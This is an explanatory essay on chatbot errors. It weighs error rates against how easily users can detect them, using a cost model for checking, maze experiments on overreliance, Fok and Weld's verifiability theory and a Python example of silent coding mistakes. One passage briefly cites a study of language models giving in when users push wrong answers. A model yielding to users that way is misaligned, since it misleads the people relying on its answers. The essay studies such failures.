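# Verifiability and accuracy: what chatbot users most need to know about errors

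## Error rate, detectability and the cost of checking

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Like its competitors, it runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People use chatbots to write letters and program code, summarise documents, solve mathematical problems and look up facts. Some of the answers are wrong, and advice to users is mostly about where errors occur, such as in answers about obscure people or in long calculations.

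On a rival view, users most need to know where wrong answers are hard to notice, because an error that somebody catches does little harm. This advice often matches advice about where errors are common. The two differ when a chatbot often makes obvious mistakes, or when it rarely makes mistakes but nobody can tell which answers contain them.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, traces the problem to training. Language models learn from fluent text that has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no pattern, but a model with no reliable trace of a person's birthday can still produce a plausible date, because dates in general are easy to imitate. When the company's researchers asked a widely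 used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three different wrong dates for his birthday.

People usually call such an answer a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, adds a reason why later training does not eliminate hallucinations. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. For example, a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

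A chatbot's wrong guesses can be hard to notice because they are plausible. The consultant John D. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (2025), calls AI output "plausible by construction". Asked for the capital of Illinois, he writes, a chatbot might wrongly name Chicago, but it wouldn't name Seattle. A half-informed reader would make the same mistake and so wouldn't notice it.

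The error rate is the share of a chatbot's answers to a given kind of request that are wrong, and accuracy is the share that are right. Refusals complicate the count. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model got slightly more questions right, but about 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 54% of the newer model's. Both are small models on a hard test, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday requests, but they show that counting only right answers can hide a threefold difference in wrong ones.

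### Reading an answer and testing it

A user can look for errors by inspection, reading the answer and judging it only by what they already know, or make an external check, such as running the code, redoing the sum or looking up the court case. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a given user can find out, by either method, whether an answer is right. It depends on the cost of checking, which includes time, money, skill and access (a subscription to a legal database, say), and on the detection probability, which is the chance that the user's check catches an error that is there.

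Reading a text over takes little effort, but it is a poor way to find errors in machine-written text. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, a position paper about scientific publishing, Ma (2026) writes, "Plausibility is what generation produces; reliability is what verification has to check." A polished paper used to take expertise and months of work, so polish was a rough sign of care. AI has made polish much easier to produce, but it has not made checking easier by nearly as much. Ma also points out that every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the check.

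Some errors are much easier to notice than others. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had AI models describe photographs and told them to speculate boldly so that they would make mistakes. Forty volunteers then looked at pictures paired with short descriptions and had 15 seconds for each to find the wrong word, if there was one. Each item went to five volunteers. For one photograph, everyone caught the false claim that the sky was cloudless, but only one person caught the false claim that the boat was wooden. The median response to the boat claim took 2.3 seconds, so most people hardly looked. The full set gives stronger evidence of this difference. It had 351 "obvious" errors, which at least four in five volunteers found, and 219 "elusive" ones, which at most two in five found, or three in five after a long search. Unlike most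 chatbot users, the volunteers had the photograph in front of them, but they also had a time limit.

People seem to get worse at checking answers as length and density increase. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers from several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the raters relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted wrong answers that were well formed.

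### Three kinds of useful task

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made an early version of the argument that detectability matters in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They applied to ChatGPT the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech that aims to persuade without regard for the truth. They had asked it some basic questions about information security, and most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong. The danger, they wrote, is that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer".

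Taken literally, that would leave the chatbot with nobody to help, since the people who can judge its answers don't need them. Narayanan and Kapoor named three kinds of task that escape the trap:

- Tasks where the user can easily check the answer. Their example is debugging: finding a fault in a program may take hours, but once somebody points it out, it is generally easy to confirm.
- Tasks where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction.
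- Tasks for which the training text contains something that acts as a source of truth. Their example is translation, because the web holds a great many pages in several languages.

Errors are tolerable in these tasks for different reasons. The programmer catches them, and the novelist isn't harmed by them. The person with a text to translate often can't catch the errors or avoid being harmed by them, and relies on there being few. So the essay includes translation solely on the basis of accuracy, though people can easily read it as a plea to forget accuracy and ask about checking. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that even a 10% failure rate is too high for many applications, which is another statement about accuracy.

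They also considered the effort of checking. A user can in theory verify that generated code has no bugs, but they thought it unclear whether this would be quicker than writing the code by hand. They described what had just happened at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Users posted thousands of wrong answers from ChatGPT, and because the answers were in the right style, experts had to vet them before anyone could remove them. This took up the experts' time, though it had saved time for the people who posted the answers. The company banned ChatGPT's answers within a week.

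They thought it far from obvious that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, for learning or in place of a search engine, but people now do both on a vast scale. They also suspected that even experts were finding mistakes harder to spot, because models were getting better at sounding convincing as fast as they were getting better at being right. They offered no data for this second conjecture, but it is the more important one, because if it is right, mistakes become harder to detect as they become rarer.

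### What a check is worth

Let e be the error rate, d the detection probability, c the cost of one check, L the loss from an undetected error, and r the cost of repairing a detected one. The last three are in the same unit, either minutes or money.

A user who never checks loses L whenever the answer is wrong, so each use costs on average

eL.

A user who checks pays c every time. With probability ed the answer is wrong and the check catches it, which costs a repair. With probability e(1 − d) the answer is wrong and slips through. That quantity is the undetected error rate. The average cost is therefore

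c + edr + e(1 − d)L.

Subtract one from the other, and checking pays when

c < ed(L − r).

The right-hand side is the chance that a check finds an error, multiplied by what finding it saves. That chance is the error rate e times the detection probability d. Checks on two tasks with equally visible errors therefore differ only in e. If d is close to zero, a check is worth little even when the error rate is high.

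Manufacturers have used a version of this rule for decades. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who wrote on quality control, proposed in 1986 that a factory should inspect either all the parts it receives or none. Under the rule as given in Michel Baudin's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), full inspection pays when the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Setting d = 1 and r = 0 in the formula above gives the same rule. Baudin explicitly assumes a test that always diagnoses correctly. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists a related condition, that a product containing a defective part always fails its final test. Perfect detection is a fair assumption when a gauge measures a machined part, but a poor one when a person reads a fluent paragraph. Chatbot errors differ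 from factory defects mainly in how far d falls short of 1.

The following numbers are invented to show how the parts interact. A missed error costs L = 500, a repair costs r = 20 and a check costs c = 5. Task A might be a spreadsheet formula the user can test on known figures, task B a summary of a field the user doesn't know, and task C a routine translation into a language the user can't read.

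| Task | Error rate | Detection probability | Cost per use, unchecked | Cost per use, checked | Missed errors per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 95% | 100 | 13.8 | 10 (checked) |
| B | 2% | 10% | 10 | 14.04 | 18 (checked) |
| B with a better check | 2% | 90% | 10 | 6.36 | 2 (checked) |
| C | 0.1% | no check possible | 0.5 | none | 1 (unchecked) |

The chatbot is wrong ten times as often on the spreadsheet formula as on the summary, yet a user who checks both misses 10 wrong formulas and 18 wrong summaries per thousand uses of each. A warning that ranked tasks by error rate would make this user worry more about the formula, even though more wrong summaries get through. It would encourage checking the formula, which costs 5 and saves 86.2, but the user wouldn't learn from it that checking the summary raises the average cost from 10 to 14.04, because the check finds two errors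 in a thousand uses and misses the other 18.

The comparison is less one-sided when measured by total cost. The unchecked summary costs 10 per use and the checked formula costs 13.8, mostly because of the thousand checks and 190 repairs. The formula becomes cheaper once a missed error costs more than 880. The case for detectability therefore gets stronger as the stakes rise, which limits its use as advice on casual questions. It also assumes that people check. Without checks, the spreadsheet task lets through 200 errors in a thousand, by far the worst result in the table.

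Task C limits the argument in the opposite direction. The user can't find errors in the translation, so by the standard of verifiability it is the worst task. But it also takes the least effort and has the fewest missed errors, because the translation contains hardly any errors. Telling the user to avoid whatever they can't verify would be bad advice here.

Raising the chance that a check catches an error in the summary from 10% to 90% cuts the cost to 6.36 and the missed errors from 18 to 2. A list of sources that the user can open might do that. Halving the error rate instead, with no checks, would cut the cost to 5 but leave 10 errors in a thousand. Which improvement is better depends on whether the user cares more about average cost or missed errors.

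The formula assumes that right answers always pass the check, which is often untrue. If the user wrongly rejected 5% of the right summaries, and each rejection added the cost of a repair, checking would cost another 0.98 per use, and a thousand checks would produce 49 false alarms and catch 2 real errors. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a work on identifying harms before developers build a system, describes a hospital model from the company Epic that predicted sepsis and failed partly because frequent false alarms wore out the staff.

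The formula also treats e and d as independent, and there is some reason to think they aren't. People who search for something rare tend to miss it. In an artificial baggage-screening experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and researchers have found it hard to eliminate. If reading chatbot answers works like this, a more accurate chatbot makes its users worse at spotting the remaining errors. By the experiment's figures, though, they would still miss fewer errors in total. Targets became fifty times rarer and people were only four times as likely to miss each one, so the number missed per thousand bags fell by a factor of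 more than twelve. Searching an X-ray image for a knife is very different from judging a paragraph, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

The formula above also assumes that a user either checks or doesn't. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on what it means for AI to save time, Lijo (2026) instead lets a worker decide how many minutes to spend checking, and assumes that each further minute has the same chance of turning up an error that is still hidden. Below a certain error rate, checking isn't worth the time. That threshold is about 0.85% in Lijo's example, where an error takes on average 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to fix later if missed. Above the threshold, a worker who knows the error rate and spends the best amount of time on checking lets errors through at 0.85%, whether the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time or 30%. A more accurate chatbot in that range lets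 the worker stop checking sooner but doesn't lower the rate of errors that get through.

That result holds only if someone who looks long enough can find every error. A programmer with a test suite is roughly in that position. A reader who doesn't know the field can study a false sentence for an hour without seeing that it's false, so d has a ceiling that more time doesn't raise. Even at that ceiling, a share of the errors gets through, and only a lower error rate can reduce the number that remain.

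### One answer, different users

The example doesn't specify the user, but d and c depend on the user as much as on the task. Cook charts uses of AI by the cost of errors and the cost of validation, and he can't place code generation because it "could be anywhere on the graph", depending on who asks and what for. An experienced programmer who could have written the code will find and fix errors fairly easily. For a non-programmer building a safety-critical system, the same code falls in the worst corner of the chart, where both are high.

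In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders see ChatGPT, most participants said they could generally tell whether an answer was right, especially on subjects they knew. One said they noticed a wrong point when they were already researching the subject. Another went by whether something seemed a "weird way to say it", which is a very weak check because language models rarely phrase anything oddly. These are self-reports, so they leave out any errors the participants didn't notice.

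How hard an answer is to check also depends on the task. Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a minute to verify. Judging an answer to a question of factual recall, however, takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same pattern when language models checked other models' solutions, with larger gains from checking on Sudoku than on factual recall. Unlike a model without a search tool, people can look a fact up, which may take only seconds if it is recorded in a source they can find and trust.

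How a system presents an answer also affects whether people catch its errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about a document. Some got passages that a search program had pulled from it, and some got an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made them quicker, but the explanations made them rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones.

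Willingness to check is different from skill at judging accuracy. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output, but fewer reported getting better at evaluating its accuracy. In interviews, students described external checks: one recounted figures by hand, another went back to the original sources, and another ran the code. These checks raise d even if students haven't learned to judge output by reading it, and they may be more realistic to teach than that skill.

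In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. They prove that two workers with almost equal ability to verify can behave very differently, because each does whatever is worth the effort, and a small difference in ability can change what that is. The invented summary task has a similar jump. At a detection probability of 50%, checking isn't quite worth the effort, so a sensible user doesn't check and lets through all 20 errors in a thousand. At 55%, checking is worth the effort, and the user lets through 9.

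Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's losses from the employer's. In the spreadsheet example, suppose a missed error costs 500, of which the user bears 40 and a client bears the rest. A check then saves the user 3.8 on average but costs 5. The user rationally skips it, and 200 wrong formulas in a thousand go out, although the check is cheap and almost perfect. Neither a warning about error rates nor advice about verifiability would change that decision.

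### Instead of accuracy, or as well as accuracy

The claim that chatbot users need to know about verifiability has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that they need to know about verifiability instead of accuracy, because the error rate hardly matters if they ask whether an answer can be checked. The weak version is that they need to know about both, and that most guidance leaves out verifiability.

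Cook's chart comes close to the strong claim. It has no axis for error rate, because he assumes AI models will always make errors. The chart would place the translation task where errors have serious consequences and answers are hard to check, though it is the safest task in the table. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their theory is related to the strong claim, but it is about explanations and doesn't require anyone to ignore error rates. Lijo's finding that better models make work faster but not cleaner is the best support here for the strong claim, within its assumptions.

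Lijo's own experiment is evidence for the other side. An AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. Verifiability was close to ideal, since the reviewer could look up any line and corrected the wrong figure all 20 times a lookup exposed it. Lijo put a wrong figure into 30% of the drafts. When told the true rate, the reviewer checked everything and let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The reviewer was a single language model working to costs written in its instructions, and people may respond less mechanically, but the logic still applies to them. Whether a check is worth making depends partly on the error rate, so a user who underestimates that rate will skip easy checks.

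In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models, each set up in three ways, on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling balances. Of the 72 combinations, 57 could do a task perfectly once, as in a sales demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy on every repeat, consistent results, citations that exist, and higher stated confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. Accuracy was at fault in 22 of the 25 that fell short, which counts against the strong claim. But it was the only fault in 2 of them, and in the other 20 an accuracy figure would have shown only part of the problem.

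When a tool gave plain answers, the reviewer had no way of choosing what to skip and had to read everything. When the tool also had to cite a passage and state its confidence, the share to be read fell to 49%, although average accuracy also fell slightly, from 96.2% to 94.8%. In 17 of 20 cases, the errors in the unread part stayed within the 1% that Ahuja allowed. Ahuja concludes that the value of such a tool depends less on how often it is right than on how much a human must still check. That is fair for these tasks, but Ahuja calculated the burden without human reviewers, and the calculation in effect assumes that a person finds every error in what they read.

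Accuracy depends on verifiability in one respect, because someone has to check answers to measure their error rate. The 0.1% figure for the translation task was invented; a real one would have to come from somebody who read both languages and checked the translations. By the rule that Lijo uses, a run of error-free answers shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given level only if the number of answers is about three divided by that level. Showing that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold therefore takes 352 drafts, all checked and free of errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A user who can't check an answer may well be right to rely on it, but only on the basis of checks that other people have made on the same kind of request.

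## Mazes: answers that are easy to check

Anyone can easily check a path drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* to study when people check an AI system's answer and when they accept it unchecked. In earlier experiments, showing an explanation next to the answer had mostly failed to reduce overreliance and had sometimes increased it. Some researchers blamed cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that people were weighing effort against reward, and that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task unaided.

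### The maze experiments

Each maze had a start and four possible exits, and participants had to pick the true one. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone got 83.5% right across the three sizes, so neither trusting the AI nor ignoring it was clearly better. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, though practice rounds with feedback gave them some idea.

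Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone choosing exits at random would score 25%.

In the first study, which had 340 participants, people without the path accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones. The researchers' account predicts this, since a path saves little effort in a maze that is already easy to solve.

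The researchers then replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which describe the same path but are tedious to follow. People given the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people shown the line, and about as many as people given no explanation. So an explanation can contain everything a person needs to prove an answer wrong and still not help, because following it is too much work.

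Rewards mattered too. In a study of 114 people working on hard mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. The main comparisons were:

| Comparison | Mazes | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of none | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of none | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
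| Highlighted path instead of none | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates come from a statistical model and are almost certainly log-odds. They can't be percentage points, because one interval elsewhere in the paper runs past 150, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. If they are log-odds, the highlighted path divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze by about 5.7, and the larger bonus divided them by about 2.5.

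Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making the errors as obvious as possible. In one version the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw it, each with three wrong suggestions. By the rule of three from the previous section, the true acceptance rate could still be almost 7%. It could be even higher, because the 45 decisions came from so few people. The blue line is also a special case, because the program has already found the error and the user only has to notice the colour.

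In the last study, 76 people chose between a maze with only the suggested exit for 100 credits and one with an explanation for fewer credits. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. That is less than 2 cents, but it shows that people valued easier checking.

These results support the idea that people check more when checking is easy, but the evidence is indirect. In a comparison of earlier studies, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies the maze study as measuring reliance, not verification. The researchers recorded which exits people accepted, so we can't tell whether someone traced the highlighted path or solved the maze from scratch.

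The design also favoured the explanations. Every wrong suggestion came with a visibly flawed path, and every right one with a valid path. The researchers call these explanations "perfect" and acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide them.

Before the mazes, the same team tried a task closer to what chatbot users do. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effect didn't look large, so the researchers stopped early and reported no figures. They concluded that five paragraphs are so quick to skim that highlighting saves little effort. That is plausible, and many participants said they had skimmed, but the researchers came up with this explanation only after the experiment failed.

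### When an explanation works as a proof

These results fit Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. They argue that for a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its answer. For example, someone following a line through a maze doesn't need to know how the AI found it.

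Their measure of success is complementary performance, which means a person and an AI system doing better together than either would alone. This is hard to achieve without a way to check the AI's answers. A person who always accepts them is only as accurate as the AI, and one who always ignores them is only as accurate as they would be alone.

With e and d as in the previous section, let h be the person's accuracy alone. If the person redoes each problem on which they catch an error and never rejects a right answer, the accuracy of the team is

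(1 − e) + edh.

Fok and Weld give an example with an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time and can recognise every right answer. Together they reach 82%. With the maze figures, a perfect checker would reach 96.7%. The team beats the AI whenever d is above zero, and beats the person working alone once d exceeds about 21%. This assumes that people solve the mazes the AI gets wrong as well as they solve the others.

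Fok and Weld compare mazes to NP-complete problems, which are yes-or-no problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, although a proposed solution is quick to check. Their example is colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, which would take a person many lifetimes to try. But checking a proposed colouring means looking at each link once, and 20 points can have at most 190 links. Similarly, finding a path through a maze may take a long search, but checking a path takes only as long as following it.

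The comparison is loose, because mazes aren't NP-complete and a computer can solve a 50-by-50 maze almost instantly by exploring its 2,500 squares. The theory depends on how much more effort the person who has to decide would need to find an answer than to check it.

### Checks that work in one direction

A valid colouring proves that the network can be coloured, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it can't. Fok and Weld point out that mazes have the same limitation. They describe the task as deciding whether any valid path exists. If the AI answers yes and draws a path through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because another path could exist. If the AI answers no, it has no path to draw, so the person has nothing to check.

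The participants in the maze experiments didn't face this problem because the researchers designed the task so that a broken path always meant a wrong exit, and people could learn this in the practice rounds. In ordinary use, a person who finds a flaw in an explanation knows only that it doesn't support the answer. They still have to solve the problem themselves to know whether the answer is wrong, so checking the explanation hasn't saved them any time.

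Verification is also a matter of degree. At one extreme are questions such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can see. At the other extreme are problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because the person would have only a short stretch left to solve.

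They also imagine an AI that has to say which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. They predict that drawing the path to its chosen exit wouldn't help much, but drawing the shortest paths to all three would. They didn't test either prediction. The second also involves some trust in the AI, because a person can easily compare three lines, but the lines don't prove that there is no shorter path to any of the exits.

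Even within one task, some wrong answers are harder to detect than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which studies whether language models give in when users push wrong answers, measures this difficulty in logic puzzles by counting the fewest clues that together contradict an answer. One wrong answer might contradict a single clue, while another can be ruled out only by combining several. Calling a whole task "easy to check" is therefore an approximation. The experiments covered language models, but people solving the same puzzles would have to combine the same clues.

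### The table of studies

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 experiments from 25 papers. For each one they record whether the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer and whether the team beat both the person and the AI:

| Did the explanation allow a check? | Did the team beat both? | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Ambiguous | 3 |

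The five successes are the maze study, two studies of trivia and Wikipedia questions, and two in which people questioned a language model before answering multiple-choice questions. The 21 failures include predicting income, reoffending, apartment prices and fraud. The ambiguous cases are sentiment analysis, logical reasoning and one image classification task. In these, the teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

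The match with the theory is perfect, but it deserves less weight than that suggests, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed a check, and they knew how each study had turned out. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classed the one with fixed written arguments, which failed, as not allowing a check, and the one with an interactive model, which succeeded, as allowing one. Interaction may well have made checking possible, but someone who didn't know the results might have classed the two alike.

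The experiments also differed in the type of explanation they used. In 18 of the 24 experiments without a check, the explanation showed which features of the case had most influenced the AI, such as a person's age or the words in a review. None of the five successes used this kind of explanation. So the table can't show whether verifiability made the difference or whether lists of influential features are just poor explanations.

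The maze study is weaker support than its row suggests. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people were more accurate in hard mazes with the highlighted path than with the suggestion alone. They didn't test whether people with the path beat the AI alone or people working alone, and complementary performance requires beating both.

The table omits one study that doesn't fit the theory, although Fok and Weld cite it in their text. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations based on examples helped teams achieve complementary performance, while explanations based on features increased overreliance. An example can give somebody a reason to doubt an answer without proving it right or wrong. Fok and Weld acknowledge that explanations sometimes reveal errors so glaring that people stop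 trusting the AI. That exception makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute.

### What later studies found

Several later experiments support the narrower claim that explanations often don't help people catch errors. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in a version of the research game Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations made people faster but didn't reduce their over-reliance on the AI, and sometimes increased it.

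In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and some of them could inspect its intermediate steps and supporting documents. Across all conditions, they got 66% right, compared with 70% for the AI alone. People who went through the steps did as well as or better than the others on the three tasks where the AI's advice was misleading. Visible steps may help people deal with bad advice, even if people using the AI are still less accurate overall than the AI alone.

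Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the reverse of the maze result. Explanations showing which features the AI had relied on reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible if the difference comes from the type of explanation. A highlighted path can be checked without solving the maze, so it is most useful when the maze is too hard to solve unaided. A list of influential features doesn't prove the answer, so it helps only people who already know enough to see that something is wrong. Most chatbot explanations of unfamiliar subjects are probably closer to the feature list, because the reader can't test the reasoning without knowing the subject.

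Other work suggests that Fok and Weld's condition is too strict. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which domain experts did visual inspection tasks from manufacturing and medicine. In the manufacturing task, experts with an AI that explained its predictions had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts with an AI that didn't. This comparison doesn't establish complementary performance, which also requires beating the AI alone. The experts could also look at the product themselves, so an explanation that directed their attention may have made checking easier, as the theory predicts.

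*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a different theory, in which an explanation is valuable if it gives people information that they lack and can use. The paper reanalyses earlier experiments on detecting deception and classifying sentiment. Explanations reliably improved decisions about deception, even though they didn't provide proof. They did little for sentiment, where they told people hardly anything new. Fok and Weld's theory doesn't account for this difference, because they class explanations for both tasks as not allowing verification. The difference is still compatible with their theory, since people can make better decisions with explanations and remain less accurate than the AI alone.

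People and AI systems can also do better together than either would alone without anyone checking the AI's answers. They need to make different mistakes, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out, and there must be some way of using the difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI judgments of whether statements were true, using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine them. The combination was more accurate than either alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) describes a system in which an algorithm assigns some patients to appointments and a person assigns the rest. Both methods depend on information about accuracy, in the form of estimates of who is likely to be right about what.

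Jain and colleagues also gave human raters an AI assistant. Showing raters its explanations, confidence scores and verdicts led to overreliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. That fits Fok and Weld's theory well, since evidence lets people check an answer instead of just accepting a verdict.

### When nobody can check

Fok and Weld limit their theory to decisions about accepting a recommendation, and say that most such decisions don't allow easy verification. Many chatbot answers aren't recommendations of this kind. An essay or a travel plan may contain dozens of claims, some easy to check and others impossible, and it may have no single right version. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to open-ended tasks.

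*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, proposes that experts check the answers that users can't. Patients take medicines they don't understand because they trust the doctors and pharmacists who do, and the paper argues that people could rely on AI outputs in the same way. This would work best for outputs that many people use, since a chatbot user who gets a new answer to a personal question usually has no expert to check it.

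Fok and Weld give a different answer, based on accuracy. They call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the AI's answer in cases where the AI is likely to do better than the person would. They prefer this to the usual definition, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, because nobody can apply that one until the outcome is known. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Someone who knows only the two overall accuracy figures can follow Fok and Weld's rule, but the result will be no more accurate than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

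## Program code: errors a computer reports and errors it does not

Running a program reveals some of its errors. A program that calls a function that doesn't exist stops with an error message when it reaches the call, whereas people in the maze study had to notice for themselves that a line crossed a wall. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that this makes invented functions the least harmful errors a chatbot can make in code.

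Willison kept meeting developers who had lost confidence in chatbots because one had invented a function or a software library. He thought they had given up over a tiny obstacle, because the user sees the error when the code runs and can fix it or paste the message back to the chatbot. Some tools run the code and correct it before the user sees it. An invented fact in an essay, however, stays there until a reader with the right knowledge notices it. Willison thinks the real risk in code is mistakes that the computer doesn't report, which he says happen all the time. He gives no figures for how often either type of error occurs, since his argument is about how likely people are to notice each one.

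### An invented function and a wrong total

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for Python code that adds up a list of orders and counts an order only once if the list repeats it. The list gives each order's number and price:

```python
orders = [("A1", 20), ("A2", 35), ("A2", 35), ("A3", 35), ("A4", 45)]
```

Order A2 appears twice, so the total should be 20 + 35 + 35 + 45 = 135. The chatbot's first attempt is:

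```python
total = sum(price for order, price in orders.unique())
```

Python lists have no function called `unique`, so the program stops with the message `'list' object has no attribute 'unique'`. The user doesn't even need to understand the message to paste it back. The chatbot then offers:

```python
total = sum({price for order, price in orders})
```

This code runs and gives 100. The curly brackets create a set, which keeps only one copy of each value. Because the set contains prices instead of orders, the code drops A3, a separate order that also costs 35, along with the repeat of A2. The total is 35 short, which a user might notice with five orders but would have no reason to suspect with five thousand.

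Running the program takes seconds and almost always exposes the invented function. It exposes the wrong total only if the user already knows roughly what the total should be, and running it again doesn't help. Finding the mistake by reading the code isn't much easier, because a correct version, `sum(price for order, price in set(orders))`, looks nearly the same.

When a chatbot invents a function, Python reports the error only when it reaches the line that calls the function. If that line deals with a rare situation, such as a payment that fails halfway, the error may not appear for months. Willison's claim that running the code makes invented functions "instantly obvious" is therefore slightly too strong. He does warn about code that rarely runs, and says he has nearly always regretted assuming it worked.

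### Visible errors as a warning

The software engineer Chris Krycho replied the following week in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*. He agreed that invented functions are the least dangerous errors but thought developers were right to lose confidence over them. Whether a function exists is one of the most basic facts about a program, and a developer can check it without running anything. Krycho argued that a tool that gets this wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. He added that if Willison works productively with chatbots, it is because Willison has learned to expect errors everywhere.

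Both can be right. An invented function does little harm itself, as Willison says, but it can be evidence about the rest of the code. If it leads the user to expect more errors, careful checking becomes more worthwhile. Neither measured whether chatbots that invent more functions also make more hidden mistakes.

Willison's own tips partly support Krycho. He advises people who see many invented details to try another model, paste in example code from the library they are using, or choose a library that has been around for a while. These tips make sense if models invent functions mostly in libraries that their training covered poorly. With those libraries, models will probably misuse real functions too, and some of the faulty code will run without an error message.

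Tools that correct their own code remove this warning. The user sees the same clean program whether the first attempt worked or ten attempts failed before one did.

### What each check can catch

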